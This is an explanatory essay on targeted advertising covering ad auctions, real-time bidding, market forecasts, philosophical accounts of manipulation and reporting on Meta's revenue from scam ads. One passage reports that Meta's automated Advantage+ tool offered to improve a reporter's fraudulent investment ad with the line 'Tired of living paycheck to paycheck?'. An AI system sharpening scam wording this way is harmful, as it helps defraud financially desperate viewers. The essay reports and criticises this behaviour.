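# Targeted advertising: profit, algorithmic selection, persuasion and harm

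## How is an ad chosen for a particular person?

Targeted advertising uses data about people to decide who sees which advertisement. The data can be as broad as a postcode or as specific as the shoes someone looked at last night. Most free search engines and social networks, and many news sites, depend on it for income. In *Making Sense of Private Advertising*, Hogan, Chator and colleagues (2025) call the kind based on people's interests and behaviour "the financial backbone of the internet". People disagree about whether targeted advertising manipulates its audience, reveals secrets or treats some groups worse than others. Much of that disagreement depends on how software that viewers never see picks one ad out of thousands just before a page appears.

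Advertisers chose their audiences long before the web. A maker of fishing rods, for example, bought space in an angling magazine. Hogan and colleagues recall a 1990s Subaru campaign that put coded number plates on the cars in its ads for LGBT readers to recognize. They regard digital targeting as a change in magnitude and precision, not in type. That seems right about the aim, but the mechanics changed in one respect. Every reader of the angling magazine saw the same page, whereas two people who open the same web page in the same second can see different ads, because a separate contest decides the slot for each of them.

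### Forms of targeting

Contextual advertising matches ads to the page, search or conversation in view. For example, an article about marathon training shows every reader an ad for running shoes. Search ads are largely contextual because the query shows what the person is looking for, though a search company can also use what it knows about the searcher.

Behavioural targeting uses a record of what a person has done, such as pages visited, purchases and clicks. A shoe ad can appear on a recipe site because the reader looked at the shoes on another site the day before. This requires a company to recognise the person, or at least their browser or phone, from one visit to the next, using cookies, logins or device identifiers. Contextual advertising can work without these. Hogan and colleagues point out that it is not perfectly private, since an ad on a page about an illness will reach people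 who read about that illness, but they judge it strongly preferable to behavioural targeting and probably private enough.

Lookalike targeting starts from an advertiser's existing customers. A shop gives the platform a list of email addresses, or of people who have visited its website, which Meta calls a custom audience. The platform then searches its own users for people who resemble that group, so the resulting lookalike audience can include people who have never heard of the shop. A statistical model uses behavioural data to find what the customers have in common, without the advertiser or anyone else having to name the traits.

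Microtargeting means sending different messages to small groups of people, selected using data about them, most often in politics. Psychological targeting means matching an ad's wording or image to a person's inferred personality.

### One slot on a large platform

When a woman scrolling through Instagram reaches a space for an ad, the whole choice of which ad to show takes place inside Meta, which owns the app, holds the data and runs the auction. Instagram tells users that this choice has two parts, the audience the advertiser selects and an auction among the ads that qualify.

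Advertisers choose their audiences in advance, using categories such as age, location and interests, or a custom or lookalike audience. Meta gives them fewer ways to target people under 18, and fewer categories to choose from when the ad offers credit, a job or housing. When the slot opens, the system gathers every ad whose audience includes this woman. A great many ads may qualify, because an audience such as "adults in France" includes tens of millions of people.

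The auction takes milliseconds, according to Dotidot's *Meta Ads auction* (2026), a guide from an advertising software vendor. For each ad that qualifies, the system computes what Instagram calls a total value score from the advertiser's bid, an estimated action rate and a quality score. The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this woman will do what the advertiser wants, such as visit a website or install an app. The quality score falls when viewers hide the ad or when it uses sensational language or clickbait. The ad with the highest total appears on her screen. The predictions may use her activity on Meta's services and elsewhere, and each click, purchase or complaint then becomes new data for the models.

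Ad delivery is the platform's choice of who sees an ad within the audience the advertiser allows. It can matter more than the ages and interests the advertiser selects. Meta's *Bidding overview*, a guide for software developers, gives two examples of settings for a campaign to promote an app. An advertiser who wants the ad widely seen sets the goal to "reach" and spends about $10 per thousand daily unique views. An advertiser who wants installations sets the goal to "app installs" and bids $10 for each one, and Facebook then delivers the ad to people who are more likely to install. The campaign objective and the event that triggers a charge are the same in both cases, and the selected audience can be the same too. Changing the goal sends the ad to different people, and audits have found that this kind of delivery can skew by race and sex even when the advertiser didn't request it.

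### The score, with an example

Instagram names the three ingredients without giving a formula. Dotidot writes it out in the form that is usual in the trade:

score = (bid × estimated action rate) + ad quality

The product in brackets is an expected value. If a shop will pay $10 for a sale, and three in a thousand viewers like this one will buy, then showing the ad once is worth three cents to the shop. Ranking ads by this product therefore gives the slot to the advertiser for whom this viewer, at this moment, is worth the most money. The quality term counteracts this by penalizing ads that annoy people, because annoyed people might close the app. Meta does not publish how it weighs quality against money, and it reserves the right to make other adjustments that affect outcomes and prices.

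In an invented example of how the formula works, three advertisers compete for a slot, all with a quality term of zero. Each has selected the same broad audience of adults, which includes both viewers in the table.

| Advertiser and bid | Chance, average viewer | Score | Chance, viewer who often clicks gambling ads | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe shop, $10 per sale | 0.3% | $0.030 | 0.3% | $0.030 |
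| Bank, $40 per account | 0.05% | $0.020 | 0.05% | $0.020 |
| Casino, $60 per deposit | 0.02% | $0.012 | 0.2% | $0.120 |

For the average viewer, the shoe shop wins and the casino comes last despite bidding the most. For the viewer who often clicks gambling ads, the casino wins with four times the shop's score. This happens without anyone asking to target gamblers, because the casino asked for deposits and the model predicted which viewers were likely to deposit money.

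With a bid of $60 per deposit, the casino beats the shoe shop for any viewer whose predicted chance of making a deposit exceeds 0.05%, or one in 2,000, so it will win many viewers who are far from habitual gamblers. It would have to bid more than $150 per deposit to win the average viewer, but only more than $15 to win the frequent clicker. For the shoe shop to win the frequent clicker against the $60 bid, its quality score would have to exceed the casino's by more than nine cents, which is three times what the shop's own bid is worth. Outsiders cannot tell whether Meta's quality scores ever carry that much weight.

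A casino that bids for deposits is in effect asking for gamblers, since it must expect to reach them. In other cases, the advertiser knows nothing about the trait that predicts a response. Cai, Shenoy and Gupta, who work at Meta, described in a talk how the company rebuilt its "Why am I seeing this ad?" tool in 2023. They said the work was difficult partly because the inputs to the ad models are extremely complex and the models make connections that are not intuitive. A prediction could therefore rest on signs of debt, illness or loneliness even if no advertiser selected those traits and no engineer wrote a rule about them.

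### Real-time bidding on the open web

Unlike Instagram, a newspaper's website may have no login for most of its readers and few advertisers of its own, so it sells its slots through other companies. *AdTech 3.0* (2026), from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes an early phase in which advertisers and publishers dealt with each other directly, followed by a "programmatic" phase in which software does the buying and selling. Real-time bidding, part of the programmatic phase, is an auction on the open web in which many companies receive data about the visitor so that they can bid. It runs roughly as follows.

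1. A reader opens an article. The publisher's ad server, which is the software that manages the site's slots, offers an open slot for sale through a supply-side platform, a company that sells on behalf of publishers.
2. An exchange sends a bid request to many possible buyers. The request describes the page and the device and usually carries an identifier for the reader.
3. Each buyer's software, known as a demand-side platform, looks up the identifier in whatever records it holds, compares the reader with its clients' campaigns, estimates the chance of a click or a sale, and answers with a price.
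4. The exchange picks a winner, as a rule the highest price, and the ad appears before the page has finished loading.

The casino's calculation works the same way on the open web. Its buying software could offer up to 1.2 cents for the average reader and up to 12 cents for someone who often clicks gambling ads. On Instagram, one company estimates every advertiser's chances, while on the open web each bidder makes its own estimate and the exchange mostly compares prices. Bidders need data about the reader to make their estimates, and the companies that lose the auction have received that data too.

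The process continues after the ad appears. Hogan and colleagues describe a meal-kit company that wants to reach busy people looking for a convenient dinner. It registers two ads, one with young children in the picture and one without. A reader sees one of them and later subscribes to a meal kit, probably on another site. Marketers call the subscription a conversion. The ad network then decides which ad to credit, a step called attribution. A common rule, "last touch", credits the most recent ad from the campaign that the person saw. The network adds up the credits and reports them to the company. If the picture with children has done better, the company will spend more on reaching parents next time, and it can then test whether those parents prefer healthy meals, and so on. But last touch credits an ad even if the person would have subscribed without seeing any, so the count doesn't show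 whether the ads caused the subscriptions.

Many firms are involved in choosing an ad. A Council of Europe overview lists data management companies, ad networks, makers of automated content and suppliers of consent tools, alongside the large platforms. Google runs an exchange (AdX), an ad server for publishers (DFP) and two buying tools (Google Ads and DV360). The European Commission's competition decision, *Google* (2025), concluded that the company is dominant both in buying tools for the open web and in publisher ad servers. *Unsealed ruling orders Google to open AdX and DFP to Prebid* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an American court has ordered Google to connect AdX and DFP to Prebid, open-source software that lets publishers collect bids from several exchanges at once. According to the same article, Google must also share bid data and accept a technical monitor for six years.

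### Who still decides anything by hand?

So far the advertiser has chosen an audience, named a bid and written an ad. Software increasingly does all three.

Advertisers handed bidding over to the platform early, and few on Meta now type in a figure like the casino's $60. The consultant Jon Loomer (2025) explains that Meta sets bids at whatever level it takes to win suitable auctions, though advertisers who want more control can set a minimum or maximum bid or a target cost per result. The score is still calculated the same way, but Meta now supplies both the bid and the prediction that multiplies it.

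Software is also taking over the choice of audience and wording, through products such as Meta's Advantage+ and Google's Performance Max. An advertiser supplies a goal, a budget and some pictures and text, and the software finds the people, places the ads and assembles or rewrites them in many versions. When the advertiser sets a very broad audience, or none at all, the delivery system does practically all of the targeting. The meal-kit company's test of two pictures becomes a continuous process. The system generates variants, shows them, counts the responses and shifts the money, and the marketer doesn't have to form any view about parents. *AI is ‘supporting rather than disrupting’ increasingly concentrated ad market growth*, in The Media Leader, reports a forecast by the advisory firm Madison & Wall that the two products will earn $60 billion in the United States in 2026 and $158 billion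 by 2030, when they would make up 27% of the country's ad market. The firm also says that AI has cut the cost of making ads and managing campaigns, which leaves more of each budget for buying space.

The ICO reports that organisations are using or exploring large language models and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy) to set campaign goals, choose audiences and coordinate purchases across several advertising systems. It calls this a new phase but adds that the older systems keep running underneath, so an agent that buys an ad still enters it in an auction. It is hard to say how widely agents are used in practice. *IAB Europe finds 86% use AI for marketing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a trade association's survey in which 86% of businesses used AI for marketing and 58% expected agents to be buying ads within a year. The survey covered only 50 businesses, and their expectations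 may not be met. AI chatbots now show ads too, with their own system for selecting them.

### The size of the market

Forecasters have raised their figures for 2026 more than once. In December 2025, WPP Media, part of a large advertising group, expected worldwide ad revenue to grow by 7.1%. By June it expected 8.9%, and its *This Year Next Year 2026 Midyear Forecast* (2026) put the total at $1.3 trillion, excluding American political ads. By December 2026 both WPP Media and Madison & Wall forecast 11%, according to The Media Leader's *Social video to overtake TV amid ‘radical uncertainty’ in global ad market* (2026). The research company WARC Media forecasts growth of 11.9%, to $1.34 trillion, in a press release published by Podnews as *Global advertising spend surges 11.9% to $1.34trn this year despite consumer caution* (2026). WARC's figures work out at $1,395 per person in the United States,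 $935 in the United Kingdom and $13 in India.

These totals include television and posters, so they overstate the market for targeted ads. WARC expects $394.6 billion to go to social media, $295.7 billion to search and $202.1 billion to retail media (ads that shops sell on their own sites, often using purchase records). Together these make up about two thirds of all ad spending. Much of this money, especially in search, goes to contextual ads, and the forecasts do not separate these from behavioural ads.

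Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon and Meta will take 59.7% of ad spending outside China in 2026, or $659.6 billion, by WARC's estimate. In June, WPP Media estimated their share at 57.6%. The rest of the market is growing much more slowly. Madison & Wall found that, excluding the three companies, the market in Europe, the Middle East and Africa grew by only 4.6% in the first half of 2026. The firm attributes the three companies' advantage to their scale, their own data and the convenience of automated buying. The auction formula suggests why data matters so much. A company with data on more purchases can better predict the next one, and a better prediction makes the same slot worth more to the advertiser who wins it.

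The most detailed recent account of online advertising alone is the European Commission's *Study on “Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks”* (2026), a 570-page report by the consultancy AWO, published in late October. Advertisers spent almost €800 billion online worldwide in 2025, including €63 billion in the EU, according to the press report by Dachwitz (2026), *Bei Online-Werbung versagt die europäische Tech-Regulierung*. Europe is therefore the third-largest market, after the United States and China. These figures do not conflict with WARC's, because they cover a different year and exclude television and print.

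According to Dachwitz's account of the study, Google and Meta dominate the advertising market in two ways. They run closed systems where they collect data on billions of people and show them ads, and they operate important infrastructure for advertising on the open web. Thousands of little-known firms, from auction platforms to data brokers, work around that infrastructure. The study attributes most of the market's harmful effects to its dependence on personal data and predicts that AI will make existing problems worse. Its official summary calls recent gains in transparency piecemeal and too small for advertisers to make informed decisions about where their money goes. By one estimate cited in the study, fraud, such as bot clicks on ads nobody saw, may have taken a quarter of all ad spending in the EU in 2025.

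## Why is targeted advertising called a high-stakes form of persuasion?

The auction formula counts what a viewer's response is worth to the advertiser, but not what it is worth to the viewer. Critics of targeted advertising build a wider argument around this gap. It has four premises:

1. Whoever chooses the message gains when the viewer acts, whether or not the action is good for the viewer.
2. The viewer did not ask for the message and cannot easily change it.
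3. Advertisers design and test the message to change behaviour.
4. The message reaches so many people that even small effects add up.

If all four premises hold, companies are steering a great deal of behaviour for profit, and little stops them when this is bad for the people concerned. *Landscape Summary* (Beer, Redden and colleagues, 2019), a literature review for the British government's data ethics centre, more briefly traces the controversy to the "purported" ability of targeting to shape behaviour and to its presence almost everywhere online. The caution in "purported" is justified because each premise is truer of some ads than of others.

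### How far does each premise hold?

A seller profits from a sale even if the buyer regrets it, but the two often want the same thing. A runner needs shoes, and the shop wants her to come back for another pair. Calo (2014), in *Digital Market Manipulation*, a law article otherwise harshly critical of marketers, grants that firms have strong reasons to help and delight their customers. Interests diverge when buyers cannot judge a product until it is too late, or when much of the profit comes from purchases that people regret. The argument that targeted advertising is high-stakes depends more on this divergence than on its other premises. If an ad leads people to things they are glad to have, careful testing and an enormous audience only make it more useful. Calo therefore wants regulators and courts to step in only where the incentives of firms and consumers clearly diverge.

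Instagram users don't ask for the ads they see, whereas someone who types "running shoes" into a search engine has more or less asked for one. Calo compares unrequested ads to door-to-door selling, for which the US Federal Trade Commission imposed a cooling-off period in 1972. A door-to-door seller reaches people before they have begun to think critically about a purchase, and phones let companies do this at any hour. The comparison is imperfect, because people can scroll past an ad without being rude. Changing which ads they see is harder. Strycharz and Segijn (2025), in *Societal Consequences of Data-Driven Advertising*, note that people can in theory reject cookies and opt out, but that many lack the knowledge, skill or motivation, or depend on the services. These controls therefore mostly protect the people who are best able to look after themselves.

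Advertisers design ads to change behaviour, and online they can experiment on thousands of people at once. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of an ad to random groups and keeps the one that gets more responses. The company does not need to know why that version won. Calo imagines sellers discovering that people pay more for silver jewellery after a power cut, and profiting from this without any psychological theory. However, an ad can get more responses by informing people as well as by pressuring them, and the winning version may just have a clearer photograph or a more visible price. It may also change very few decisions.

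Targeted advertising may be high-stakes even if it changes very few decisions, because its audience is large. *Measuring Automated Influence* (Susser and Grimaldi, 2021) cites an experiment with ads matched to psychological traits that reached over 3.5 million people, though even the targeted ads led to a purchase less than 1% of the time. In an audience that size, an ad that changed one decision in 10,000 would change about 350. But scale multiplies benefits as well as harms, and it makes no difference if the ad doesn't influence anyone.

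### What counts as manipulation?

Critics usually call objectionable influence "manipulation." The word needs a definition because all ads try to influence people, and much influence is harmless.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation by contrast with persuasion and coercion. Persuasion, in their sense, offers people reasons that they can evaluate. Coercion restricts a person's options until the only rational course is the one the coercer wants. Both happen in the open, whereas manipulation is hidden. A manipulator intentionally influences someone's decision by exploiting a vulnerability, in a way that the person is unaware of and could not easily discover. Deception, which plants a false belief, is one way to manipulate someone, but a manipulator can also work on desires, emotions or mental shortcuts without lying. Nudging,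 a term from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, means arranging the setting of a choice to influence the outcome while leaving every option open. Only some nudges are manipulative. A nutrition label gives people information to consider, whereas a cafeteria that puts salad at eye level relies on their not thinking about the choice.

On this account, a visible ad can still have a hidden influence, because the viewer does not know why it appeared or which weakness it exploits. Susser and colleagues do not object to a doctor whose contact details appear on a health website. They would condemn a psychiatrist who aimed ads at people with signs of depression when they were likely to feel worst, even though the treatment might help them, because manipulation damages autonomy, meaning a person's capacity to decide for reasons they recognise as their own. A good outcome can sometimes outweigh that damage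 but does not undo it.

Calo takes the term "market manipulation" from Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar, who argued in 1999 that companies exploit consumers' predictable errors, such as seeing $9.99 as closer to $9 than to $10. He sums up the idea as "nudging for profit". Digital market manipulation is tailored to the individual, unlike a $9.99 price that every shopper sees. The company records what each customer does, finds the circumstances in which that customer acts against their own interest, and targets them in those circumstances. In Calo's example, an obese man who is trying to stop snacking gets a text from the nearest doughnut shop when he is least likely to resist. One marketing study had already recommended selling beauty products on Monday mornings, on the grounds that women feel less attractive then.

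Good salespeople have always read their customers, and mass marketers have always automated. Calo thinks the combination is new, and calls it "the systemization of the personal". He sees a red flag when a company does this and its interests diverge from the customer's. The test doesn't require secrecy, so the doughnut text could meet it even as an open offer. Calo was partly forecasting. In 2014 he thought that digital advertising was still mainly about relevance, or finding the right person for an existing ad, and that the search for the right pitch for each person was only beginning.

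The philosopher Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation need not be hidden. He imagines Zaire, an expert in online marketing who has no plans for children. As her 30th birthday approaches, she sees more and more ads for baby products. She knows how the targeting works and what the advertisers want, yet she begins to doubt her decision. Klenk still regards the ads as manipulative. He adds that if manipulation had to be hidden, it would cease whenever the target noticed it, so whether the same conduct by a seller counted as manipulation would depend on how alert the buyer was. Governments might then prefer educating the public to restraining sellers.

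Klenk defines manipulation by the influencer's attitude. Someone manipulates when they try to make another person do, think or feel something and don't care whether their method reveals any reasons for it. Klenk first called this attitude carelessness. He now calls it indifference because, as he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, "carelessness" suggested laziness, and many manipulators are clever and scheming.

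Klenk's definition of manipulation fits advertising almost too well. Ad delivery systems favour ads that get a response, whether or not those ads give people a reason to respond, and a brand film showing a happy family and a sunset is made with much the same aim. Klenk accepts that his definition covers some innocent behaviour, including that of parents with small children. He does not treat manipulation as wrong in itself, so calling an ad manipulative does not settle whether it is objectionable.

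The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) covers further rival theories, including manipulation as trickery and as pressure, and finds problems with all of them. For instance, nagging and guilt trips are easy to notice, which counts against the view that manipulation must be hidden. The entry cites Anne Barnhill, who suggests that in practice, agreeing on a definition matters less than finding the feature of an influence that prompts the charge of manipulation and asking whether that feature is a problem.

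### Four ads

Applied to particular ads, the three accounts often disagree.

| Ad | Hidden influence | Digital market manipulation | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe ad after a shoe search | No | No | Depends on why the shop chose it |
| Loan ad that reaches someone in debt | Yes, if the lender aims at desperation | Yes, if the lender profits from the borrower's weakness | Likely |
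| Diet ad that reaches someone with an eating disorder | No, unless someone aims at the illness | Yes, if the system seeks out the illness for profit | Likely |
| Ad reworded for an anxious personality | Yes | Yes, if interests diverge | Likely |

The shoe ad is easy to defend because the viewer can guess why it appeared, and wanting shoes is not a weakness. It becomes objectionable if the shop adds a false notice that only one pair is left, because the notice rushes the buyer into deciding without thinking. Someone might still object that the ad appeared on a recipe site the viewer visited the next day, but that complaint is more about tracking than persuasion.

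Susser and colleagues mention banks that might aim high-interest loans at financially desperate people. The same targeting could bring a cheaper loan to someone struggling with an expensive one, so the terms of the loan matter as much as the audience. People also move into and out of debt. Strycharz and Segijn argue that vulnerability fluctuates with stress, circumstances and even website design, and is not limited to fixed groups such as children.

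Intent is a harder condition to apply. The lender may have asked only for applications, and the delivery algorithm may have selected people in debt. Nobody set out to exploit a vulnerability, so the ad may not meet a definition that requires intent, while Klenk's requires only that the lender did not care. A lender who notices the pattern and keeps paying for it seems to intend it, but many advertisers will never notice, and the effect on the borrower is the same.

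The diet ad may be honest and may suit most of the people who see it, but it could make the illness worse for someone with an eating disorder. She may know why it appeared, as Zaire did, and knowing may not help her. The ad can harm her even if nothing is hidden, nobody intends the harm and she buys nothing. If manipulation means hidden influence, this ad is not manipulative, though it may be the most dangerous of the four. That is a good reason not to decide which ads deserve attention by whether they count as manipulation.

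Rewording an ad for an anxious viewer is an example of persuasion profiling. Calo describes a toothpaste ad that reads "best selling" for people who follow the crowd and "while supplies last" for people who react to scarcity. Each viewer sees one version and has no easy way to learn that others exist, so this is the clearest case of hidden influence, even if only toothpaste is at stake. A defender could say that wording fitted to a person's worries gives them the reasons they care about, as a doctor does when choosing words for a nervous patient. That defence works if a burglar-alarm company tells a worried viewer something true and useful, but not if the company stirs up the worry to sell alarms.

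### The case for targeted ads

Economists began to analyse advertising in the 1930s and 1940s, when critics attacked it as wasteful and monopolistic. *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (Bagwell, 2007), a survey of the field, begins with three views of advertising, which *Advertising* (Caillaud, 2016) defines. On the persuasive view, ads change people's tastes and make similar products seem different. On the informative view, people learn from ads what products exist and what they are like. On the complementary view, ads leave tastes unchanged but add something to the product, such as the prestige of a watch that other people recognise.

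The informative view offers a strong defence of advertising. Finding out what is for sale, and at what price, takes time, and shoppers cannot go to a cheaper shop they have never heard of. Ads spare them the search and make them more willing to leave a shop that raises its prices, so sellers have to compete harder. Bittlingmayer writes in *Advertising* that most economists today side with the defenders of advertising most of the time. Targeting arguably strengthens their case. A maker of left-handed fishing reels could never have afforded television ads, but it can pay to reach the few thousand people who might want its reels, and if it pays per sale, it has little reason to bother anyone else.

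This reasoning justifies the shoe ad very well. It justifies an ad with no price or facts less well, and it hardly justifies the reworded toothpaste ad, since both versions describe the same product. It also depends on taking a purchase as a sign that the buyer benefits, which critics dispute for gambling and high-interest loans.

Platforms add that people like relevant ads. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, wrote in 2019 that people consistently tell the company that "if they're going to see ads, they want them to be relevant". Strycharz and Segijn partly support him, reporting that consumers find data-driven ads convenient and see financial benefits in them. But Beer and colleagues found several surveys in which most people disliked current targeting, and disliked it more as they learned about it, although young people minded less. These findings are compatible if people like the relevance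 but dislike the tracking behind it. A preference for relevant ads does not show that people want companies to record their behaviour, especially since contextual advertising can provide some relevance without doing so.

A different defence is that critics overrate the technique. Robert Arrington held that advertising very seldom manipulates anyone. Crisp replied in *Persuasive Advertising, Autonomy, and the Creation of Desire* that persuasive ads create desires in a way that removes the possibility of a decision. Michael Phillips later gathered a large body of evidence that critics vastly overestimate advertising's power, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Sceptics can also find some support in the earlier alarm over subliminal advertising. James Vicary's experiments with it became notorious in the 1950s and turned out to be bogus, as Calo recounts, yet American broadcasting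 regulators took up the subject twice. Susser and Grimaldi describe sceptics who think that critics of targeting have likewise believed the industry's sales talk. Vladeck, in a published response to Calo, accepts his description of the power of digital marketing but thinks that some factors may reduce the risks.

This objection is serious because the argument from audience size assumes that the ads have an effect to multiply. Calo replies that the objection seems inconsistent with how much companies spend on marketing. But that spending is weak evidence, since a company that relies on last-touch attribution may be paying for sales that would have happened anyway. Susser and Grimaldi argue more convincingly that many of the harms do not depend on whether the ads work. Collecting the data can invade privacy even if nobody buys anything, and ads that persuade no one can still irritate people,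 waste their time and make them distrust sellers. These harms support objections to tracking and to particular ads, but the claim that targeting is a powerful form of persuasion still depends on its measured effects, which Susser and Grimaldi found to be mixed and to vary with the context.

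## Do platforms profit from harmful ads, and who is shown them?

Scam ads are a good test of the premise that whoever chooses the message gains when the viewer acts, even if the action is bad for the viewer. A shoe shop and its customer can both benefit from a sale, but a fake investment scheme makes money only by taking it from victims. The platform collects its fee in both cases, but it also has reasons to keep scams out: victims may leave, honest advertisers may complain and governments may impose fines. Outsiders can seldom tell which incentive is stronger, because platforms do not publish what harmful ads earn them. Meta is an exception only because its internal documents reached a reporter.

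Reuters published a series on those documents in November and December 2025. Jeff Horwitz wrote the series, partly with Engen Tham. It won a Pulitzer Prize, and the Pulitzer Prizes have reproduced the stories in full. Staff in Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety teams had written the documents over about four years. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said they "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams".

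### How much do scam ads earn?

Late in 2024, Meta's staff projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of the year's revenue, or about $16 billion. That total includes ads for illegal casinos and banned medical products, so not all of it comes from fraud. Staff also estimated that "higher risk" scam ads, those with clear signs of fraud, were shown 15 billion times a day and brought in about $7 billion a year. That is roughly an eighth of a cent per showing, far less than a victim can lose. The FBI seized $214 million from the promoters of a single stock fraud that had found its victims through Facebook and Instagram ads.

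Stone called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said Meta later found that the true figure was lower, but he declined to give it. He also said Meta made the estimate to validate its planned spending to fight fraud and other abuses, and then went ahead with that spending. His account is plausible, since a team that wants a budget has reason to count broadly. But executives also used 10.1% as the baseline for their targets of 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. Even if half of the $16 billion came from honest advertisers, $8 billion would still have come from dishonest ones.

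Meta bans an advertiser only when its automated systems are at least 95% certain of fraud. A high threshold helps protect honest shops, since software that reviews a vast number of advertisers will make mistakes, and a ban can ruin a shop. If the system's estimates are accurate, one in five advertisers rated 80% likely to be fraudulent is innocent. However, Meta could hold back a suspect's ads until it has checked who the advertiser is, which would only delay an honest shop's ads. The risk of mistakes also does not explain why the rules favoured big spenders. Meta blocked a small advertiser after at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" collected more than 500 strikes and stayed on the platform.

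The best-known number in the documents is probably the revenue guardrail. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of total revenue. That was about $135 million out of $90 billion, or one sixty-seventh of what the 10.1% estimate would imply for the same period. Stone replied that the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Comparing it with the 10.1% estimate also makes the guardrail look tighter than it was, because when Meta removes an ad, the next-best ad fills the slot and the company loses only the difference in revenue. But the guardrail also had to cover revenue lost when the team blocked honest ads by mistake.

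Reuters also found that people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them. This is expected from the auction formula, because a click raises the estimated action rate for similar ads. Someone who has just fallen for a fake investment scheme therefore becomes a more valuable viewer for the next one, even though nobody at Meta has decided to pursue victims.

In Meta's defence, Stone said in November 2025 that user reports of scam ads had dropped by 58% worldwide over 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far that year. The drop is encouraging, but people may also stop reporting scams if nothing happens when they do. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudsters' messages. A large number of removals can mean better detection or more scams. Neither figure measures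 what share of the ads people see is fraudulent.

### Penalty bids

For suspects below the 95% threshold, Meta devised what its staff called penalty bids, which make a likely scammer pay more to win an auction. Suppose the casino from the earlier example is unlicensed, Meta suspects it but isn't certain enough to ban it, and the penalty halves its score. Suppose also that the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up.

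The casino scores $0.120 and the shoe shop $0.030 for the viewer who often clicks gambling ads. Without a penalty, the casino wins and pays $0.030. The penalty halves its score to $0.060. It still wins, but must pay $0.060 to beat the shop because each cent it offers now counts as half a cent. A second viewer has a 0.08% chance of making a deposit, which gives the casino a score of $0.048. The penalty halves that to $0.024, so the shoe shop wins. If Meta bans the casino, the shop wins both viewers and has to beat only the bank's $0.020.

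| Viewer's chance of a deposit | No penalty | Score halved | Casino banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | Casino pays $0.030 | Casino pays $0.060 | Shoe shop pays $0.020 |
| 0.08% | Casino pays $0.030 | Shoe shop pays $0.024 | Shoe shop pays $0.020 |

Fewer casino ads win, but each one earns more. Meta gains three cents on the first viewer and loses 0.6 cents on the second, so its total revenue falls if viewers like the second outnumber those like the first by more than five to one. Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests had shown fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue overall. The example is consistent with that, but it also shows that the penalty does least for the people at greatest risk, because the casino ad disappears for viewers who were unlikely to gamble but still reaches the viewer most likely to.

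Meta used the penalty on some very large customers. In 2024, it found that more than half the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 biggest advertisers, broke its rules against deceptive practices. Meta charged the company more instead of dropping it, though Meta says it later cut ties. Reuters sent someone to Beijing Tengze's listed headquarters and found that the address did not exist.

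### Could Meta have shown fewer?

Meta's business in China gives some evidence that it can reduce scam and other banned ads when it tries, so its revenue from them may reflect its priorities as well as the difficulty of detecting them. Chinese companies cannot advertise on Facebook to people in China, but they spent more than $18 billion in 2024 to reach people abroad. Meta calculated that about 19% of this came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. After Meta set up an anti-fraud team, the share fell to 9% in the second half of 2024.

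The team was then told to pause, which a document attributed to an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", meaning Mark Zuckerberg. Meta disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back at about 16%. Stone said that Meta had always intended the team to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide, including in China. Whatever Zuckerberg said, Meta had shown that it could halve the problem within months. In May 2025, staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of rule-breaking ads in a month, mostly through Meta's protected Chinese partners. When someone asked whether the company would punish those partners, a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". Stone said that the figures were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

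Horwitz also tested the defences. He told three agencies he wanted to run banned ads, and paid each $30 or less to set up an account. His ads promised a weekly return of 10%, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. They ran for a week and reached more than 20,000 people. One man who answered had been up all night looking for work. Meta's automated tool, Advantage+, offered to improve the ads with the line "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" The tool's normal function is to find words that get a response.

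### Who sees problematic ads?

Meta's documents give totals but contain little information about who saw the ads. The best evidence on that comes from Ali, Goetzen and colleagues (2023), in *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook*. They recruited Facebook users, 132 of whom stayed active, and used a browser extension to collect the ads each person saw on desktop for three months between November 2021 and September 2022. The extension also recorded Facebook's explanation of how each advertiser had chosen its audience. Human raters sorted more than 32,000 of the ads into categories, and each month participants said what they liked and disliked about a sample of the ads they had seen.

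Participants disliked about half of the deceptive ads, clickbait, and ads for things that Facebook appears to prohibit, such as tobacco or unsafe supplements. They disliked 44% of ads on sensitive subjects such as loans, gambling and weight loss, compared with 29% of neutral ads. Ali and colleagues call these four categories problematic, but the label is broad. Roughly a third of the ads under it were financial, ranging from loans at very high interest to ordinary savings accounts. Plainly deceptive ads made up 1.8% of the total.

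Problematic ads made up 10% of what the median participant saw, but more than three times that share for some. Deceptive ads were the most concentrated, with 36 people receiving 80% of the showings, while the same share of neutral ads was spread over 60 people. Some concentration is inevitable because heavy users see more ads of every kind, so only the gap between 36 and 60 needs explaining.

Age partly explains who saw problematic ads. The share of such ads was about five percentage points higher among participants born before 1980 than among younger ones, with an uncertainty range of two to eight points. The older group saw more clickbait and deceptive ads. Women's share of problematic ads was about six points lower than men's, mainly because women saw fewer financial ads. Men may therefore have seen more ads for bad loans, but also more useful offers.

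The paper's results are narrower than its abstract's claim that minority groups are especially likely to see problematic ads. Black participants saw more clickbait, by 1.3 points, but not clearly more problematic ads overall. Hispanic participants saw more deceptive ads only among ads that advertisers had not targeted, where the difference was 2.8 points. The panel included 32 Black and 16 Hispanic people, and the researchers made dozens of comparisons, so an isolated result of this size could be due to chance. The age difference is more reliable because it appears in both analyses.

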